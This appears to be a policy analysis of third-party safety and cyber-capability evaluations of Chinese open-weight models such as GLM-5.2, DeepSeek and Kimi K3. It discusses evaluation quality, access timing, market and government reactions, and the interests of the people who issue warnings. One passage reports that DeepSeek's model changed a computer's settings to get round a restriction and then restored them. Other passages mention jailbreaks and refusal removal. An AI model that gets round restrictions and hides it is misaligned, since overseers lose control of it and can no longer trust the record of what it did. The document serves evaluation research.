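A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. This scoring method puts models that took different tests on one scale, but it assumes that a single number can describe all of a model's abilities. Individual models can also do better than the trend. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, and that its hacking ability matched that of a model released four months earlier.

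The estimates differ on whether the gap is growing. The analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that it has grown since R1, and Epoch AI's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The UK institute found that the gap in hacking shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. These trends can all be real, because they concern different skills and models.

These figures measure how long open models took to close past gaps with closed models. They are not forecasts, and they leave out any lead that no open model has closed. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking ability that the UK institute had seen. The institute's estimate does not show how long open models will take to catch up with these two.

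People preparing defences against hacking should plan for the shortest credible lag, about four months, because being ready late does much more harm than being ready early. The private tests are the better guide for a company choosing a model for unusual work, since its own tasks won't be in anyone's training data.

### What a competent evaluation looks like, and who can pay for it

A competent evaluator of an open-weight model tests the weights directly. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2, after first reproducing some of Z.AI's published scores to make sure that its own set-up was not limiting the model's performance. It also disclosed its computing budgets and margins of error. Fangcun and Concordia warned about test awareness. Fangcun also found that DeepSeek's model could change a computer's settings to get round a restriction and then restore them, so evaluators need a record of the whole run,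 not just its final state.

The terms of the work also matter. DeepSeek paid Concordia for its November assessment, but Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two had agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. Independence from the developer being evaluated may not be enough, because evaluators can also have ties to other developers. Tencent, a competitor of DeepSeek, has worked with Fangcun on testing its Hy4 model, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia compared DeepSeek's model with one from Z.AI, Concordia's partner in writing a risk framework. Neither connection shows bias, but readers should know about both.

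None of these evaluations reported training a model as an attacker would, which is the most important step in testing open weights. SaferAI, FAR.AI, Fangcun and Concordia tested models through APIs. CAISI had the weights but did not remove the model's refusals. The UK institute made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, and says its results probably underestimate them slightly as a result. All of these results are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could get from the models, and the lag estimates have the same weakness.

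Running the tests often takes little time or money. FAR.AI's attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of an attacker's time. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the UK institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. An evaluation that gives each model the same number of attempts won't measure that advantage.

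More realistic tasks cost more to run. Epoch AI spent roughly $1,000 per exploit when it used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. Private test questions, specialists to write them and servers large enough for the biggest models cost even more, and an attack like the one OpenAI simulated on gpt-oss could cost millions of dollars. Government institutes and large developers can afford most of this, but a nonprofit or university group usually has to pick one part. Removing a model's refusals is the best place to start, because it is cheap and would make many existing tests better estimates of what an attacker could get from the model.

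Money can't make up for late access. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI published the weights. The assessment was fast and could help companies decide whether to use the model, but it came too late to affect the release. To affect a release, an outside evaluator needs the weights, permission to modify them and enough time to test them before the public can download them.

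## How markets, rivals and unclear norms affect which warnings are heard

Even when outside evaluators finish before the weights are public, the developer may release them anyway. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing bodies, came out on 23 July. The model had helped with hacking tasks without refusing. Moonshot published K3's weights four days later, and American cloud companies soon offered the model to their customers.

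Other claims about Chinese models have had much quicker effects. Within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, investors sold chip shares and governments banned DeepSeek's app, but warnings about misuse of the model's weights changed little.

### DeepSeek R1 in January and February 2025

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek released R1 |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, which cut its market value by nearly $600 billion |
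| 29 January | Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalogue, and Amazon followed a day later |
| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the DeepSeek app |
| 31 January | Cisco published its jailbreak test |
| 4 February | Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices |
| 15 February | South Korea suspended new downloads of the app |

Microsoft started offering R1 two days before Cisco reported that all 50 harmful prompts it tried on the model had worked. Microsoft said it had run its own safety tests first, but Cisco's result came too late to affect its decision. According to *DeepSeek's hidden security risks foreshadow AI's future* (Albergotti, 2025), the security company Palo Alto Networks also found R1 particularly vulnerable to three jailbreaking techniques.

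The government bans dealt with a different danger. DeepSeek's app, which topped Apple's App Store for more than a week, collected a lot of data about its users and sent it to China. Officials already had the power to protect personal data and decide what went on government phones, and their staff could easily use another chatbot. Banning the app had almost no effect on copies of the weights running on American servers, which don't need to send anything to China.

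Alex Stamos, a security executive at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that the risks from R1's weights were still mostly theoretical. R1 could only produce text, and he expected the danger to grow once people could download models that could control computers. This was a reasonable forecast, but it gave a company choosing a model in February 2025 little reason to avoid R1.

Senator Josh Hawley wanted to restrict the models themselves, with prison sentences for Americans who used Chinese ones. But he justified his bill by arguing that money and data would flow to China and that America needed to protect its economic superiority. Someone who shared those concerns could have supported the bill without caring whether R1 refused to help with a weapon.

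R1 is only one case, but it suggests that people act on a warning more readily when the danger affects them directly and they already have an inexpensive way to avoid it. By contrast, if a customer misuses an open-weight model that a company hosts, most of the harm falls on strangers.

### What Nvidia's share price measured

Nvidia's loss on 27 January was the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University study by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025). A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. After R1, it seemed that developers could build strong models with fewer chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. But cheaper models might also attract more users and so increase demand for chips.

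Nvidia's share price could not measure the risk of misuse. Suppose two new models are equally capable and cost the same to run, but one refuses every dangerous request and the other refuses none. Investors would expect about the same demand for chips from both, so the share price should move in the same way after either release.

Misuse could affect Nvidia's share price indirectly if investors expected it to lead to regulation. If they saw a 2% chance of a restriction that would cut the company's value by 5%, for example, the expected loss would be 0.1% (0.02 × 0.05), which is too small to detect in a 17% fall.

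The market reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 was just as hard to interpret. On the day after the launch, Taiwan's main index closed down more than 6% and Japanese markets fell 4% (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026, *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances*). The Nasdaq closed down 1.4% and Nvidia lost more than 2% (CNN Newsource, 2026, *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market*). But oil prices were also rising because of American attacks in Iran, and Google's parent company had reportedly delayed a major model.

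Chip shares lost about 10% that week, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article. CNN Newsource reports that they fell only 1.6% on the Friday after the launch, so most of the week's loss came earlier, and K3 probably didn't cause all of it.

Investors who feared cheap Chinese AI may also have misjudged the competition. K3 cost about $0.94 per task in independent tests, roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. American shares had recovered quickly after R1 because technology companies kept spending heavily on data centres, and neither the fall nor the recovery was evidence about safety.

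But a sudden loss of billions of dollars attracts attention. Albergotti wrote at the time that the excitement about DeepSeek had overshadowed the debate about whether Chinese models would make the United States more vulnerable to cyberattacks.

### Do safety findings put buyers off?

Chinese open-weight models became more popular in the months after R1. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. By September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on the site started from a Chinese model. The early jailbreak tests did not stop this growth, but they may have slowed it.

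To estimate the effect of a warning, a researcher would need to compare the model with a similar one that received no warning. In an invented example, the first model's weekly downloads fall from 100,000 to 80,000 after a bad safety report, while the other's fall from 50,000 to 45,000. The first model kept 80% of its downloads and the second kept 90%. Since 0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89, the report may have reduced downloads by about 11%, not 20%. This estimate would still be uncertain because news coverage of the report could attract some users and put others off.

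The evidence about what buyers want is somewhat better. Meinhardt and colleagues found that R1 and its sister model V3 appealed to users because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for many purposes. According to InternetUA, the delivery company DoorDash saves money by using Anthropic's models for its hardest work and Moonshot's for less demanding tasks. A company choosing a model to sort delivery complaints has little reason to consider what the model knows about virology.

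Safety may matter more to other customers. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that the company's focus on safety had helped it win large business clients, Transformer reported. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and "safety" for a bank may mostly mean that a chatbot won't leak customer data or embarrass the bank. A buyer with those concerns can still ignore a test of bioweapons knowledge.

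### The warnings about Kimi K3

K3 attracted several kinds of warning within two months, and what happened next depended heavily on the kind.

| Warning | Who gave it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot copied an American model and used restricted chips | The White House, 22 July 2026 | Talk of sanctions, but American clouds still offered K3 |
| K3 helps with hacking | The UK and US testing bodies, 23 July | Moonshot released the weights, then limited hacking skills in the next model |
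| Jailbroken Kimi models discuss weapons | The security company Mindgard, by email on 27 July | Moonshot replied after the BBC asked about it |

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 through a technique called distillation. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over stolen intellectual property. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models launched so close together. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance.

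Google announced support for K3 on its cloud days after the accusation, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Helps Chinese Firm Accused by White House of Copying US AI*. The model reached Microsoft's platform on 30 July through another company, Fireworks AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Amazon added it in September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地*.

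K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, put the big three U.S. cloud platforms in a strong position to ask for safety evidence. Moonshot also needed them, since it was seeking up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). K3's licence requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue from hosting models to reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3. Those negotiations could have covered safeguards as well as price.

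Mindgard got a slower response. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later and published its findings on 12 September. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică* reports that, by Mindgard's account, Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot said its internal tests had found a high refusal rate for such requests. Both companies could be right, because high refusal rates often fall sharply after a jailbreak. Moonshot had less reason to hurry because Mindgard had not shown that the model's dangerous answers would work in practice.

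The hacking warning is the only one that may have changed a later model. In October Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro. The new model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody had independently verified these scores. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so removing the data slowed the increase but didn't reverse it.

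Moonshot announced the model eight days after China proposed export controls on AI tools for hacking. It could hardly have filtered the data and trained the model in that time, so it probably decided to filter the data before the proposal. It may have been responding to the July assessment, expecting rules from Beijing, or worried about its reputation abroad.

### Who benefits from each claim

Almost everyone who speaks publicly about open-weight models has something to gain from the debate.

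| Speaker | Possible interest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers | Keeping customers who could switch to a free model | Anthropic warns that safeguards don't survive release |
| Open-model developers and hosts | Gaining users and hosting income | Hugging Face says open models help defenders |
| Chip makers | Selling hardware to anyone who runs a model | Nvidia argues against early restrictions |
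| Security vendors | Selling tests, filters and monitoring | Mindgard publicises a jailbreak |
| Campaign groups | Winning attention, donations and policy changes | SaferAI warns against releasing dangerous capabilities |
| Governments | Protecting national security and domestic industry | American officials accuse Moonshot of theft |

One company can have several interests at once. Google sells access to its own closed models and also rents out the Nvidia-based machines on which customers run K3. Nvidia lost a great deal of market value when R1 appeared, but it benefits when people need its chips to run a large open model. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disputed the White House's account of how Moonshot built K3. He would have good reason to dispute it whether or not it was true, since a breach of the export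 rules could lead to tighter limits on Nvidia's sales.

Security companies can also profit from a problem they help reveal. Cisco published the alarming test of R1, and in 2026 it released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. The same week, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that filters text and images, as The Next Web reported. Both products could be useful, and a company that works on security every day may well notice a real danger first.

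Campaign groups and governments have less obviously commercial motives. SaferAI doesn't sell a rival to GLM-5.2, but a nonprofit that finds no danger may struggle to raise money. American officials may exaggerate a Chinese model's dangers to justify restrictions, or its weaknesses to show that the United States is still ahead.

### Checking an interested claim

An interest tells a reader how much to trust a speaker's word, but nothing directly about whether the claim is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then a company warns about it. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

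0.3*a* ÷ (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*),

where *a* is the chance that the company would give the warning if the model were dangerous and *b* the chance that it would do so if the model were harmless.

If the company is careful and disinterested, *a* might be 0.9 and *b* only 0.1, and the probability rises to about 79%. If it would profit from the warning and would give it 90% of the time whether or not the model is dangerous, the probability stays at 30%. The warning is then no evidence either way, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the company's profit motive that the danger isn't real.

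Test results that others can repeat matter much more than the speaker's motives. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) warned that the gap between controllable models and openly available ones was shrinking. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would benefit if customers distrusted open models. But his warning relied on the UK AI Security Institute's published measurements, which show a shrinking gap in hacking.

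A reader can also reject a policy as reckless and still accept the finding cited to support it. For example, an article in Just Security argues that the United States should take direct action to weaken China's AI developers, and it cites CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every test request for help with hacking and online scams.

Claims that go against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Moonshot's admission that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than its predecessor is more believable than its claim that filtering helped, because the admission could only make customers and regulators more nervous. Amodei's opposition to a ban on open-weight models also deserves extra weight, because the ban would have removed some of Anthropic's competitors.

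### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

The joint assessment of K3 produced very different headlines. In the South China Morning Post, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) emphasised how far the model trailed. TechInformed led with the fact that K3 had completed a simulated network attack. Both were accurate, but a reader who saw only one could easily have been reassured or alarmed, depending on which it was.

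On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so the test showed that K3 could complete the attack but gave little information about how often. UK AISI and CAISI described their results as preliminary and based on a small set of tests.

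Whether these figures make the release look safe depends on the standard.

| Standard | What the results show | Likely verdict on releasing K3 |
|---|---|---|
| No more dangerous than the best closed models | K3 is far behind them | Acceptable |
| No more dangerous than the best open-weight model | K3 is ahead of GLM-5.2 | Adds some risk |
| Unable to attack a company's network by itself | K3 can attack small, weakly defended ones if someone directs it and gives it initial access | Unacceptable |

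Even if they agreed on all the numbers, Moonshot could defend the release by the first standard and a critic could condemn it by the third. In October Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, this rule would also have permitted K3's release.

People can also disagree about whether to judge a release by its outcome or by the process behind it. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests, Transformer said that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible, but that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Both can be true, since a driver who doesn't check the brakes is careless even if the brakes work. DeepSeek's defenders could still point to the lack of serious harm while its critics point to the missing tests.

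Without an agreed standard, people can also use a release to support policies they already favoured. David Sacks called K3 worrying and blamed American regulation for slowing the country down, according to Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi complained that many commentators wanted another "DeepSeek moment" because it would help them argue against rules of any kind. A columnist in Semafor's *View* judged K3 overhyped and not yet capable of much damage, but concluded that bans would be futile and that society should prepare for stronger models without safeguards.

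If Moonshot had said in June 2026 which hacking result would make it delay K3, the 23 July assessment could have shown, while the weights were still private, whether the model had reached that point. These policy disagreements would remain even with a standard set before the tests.
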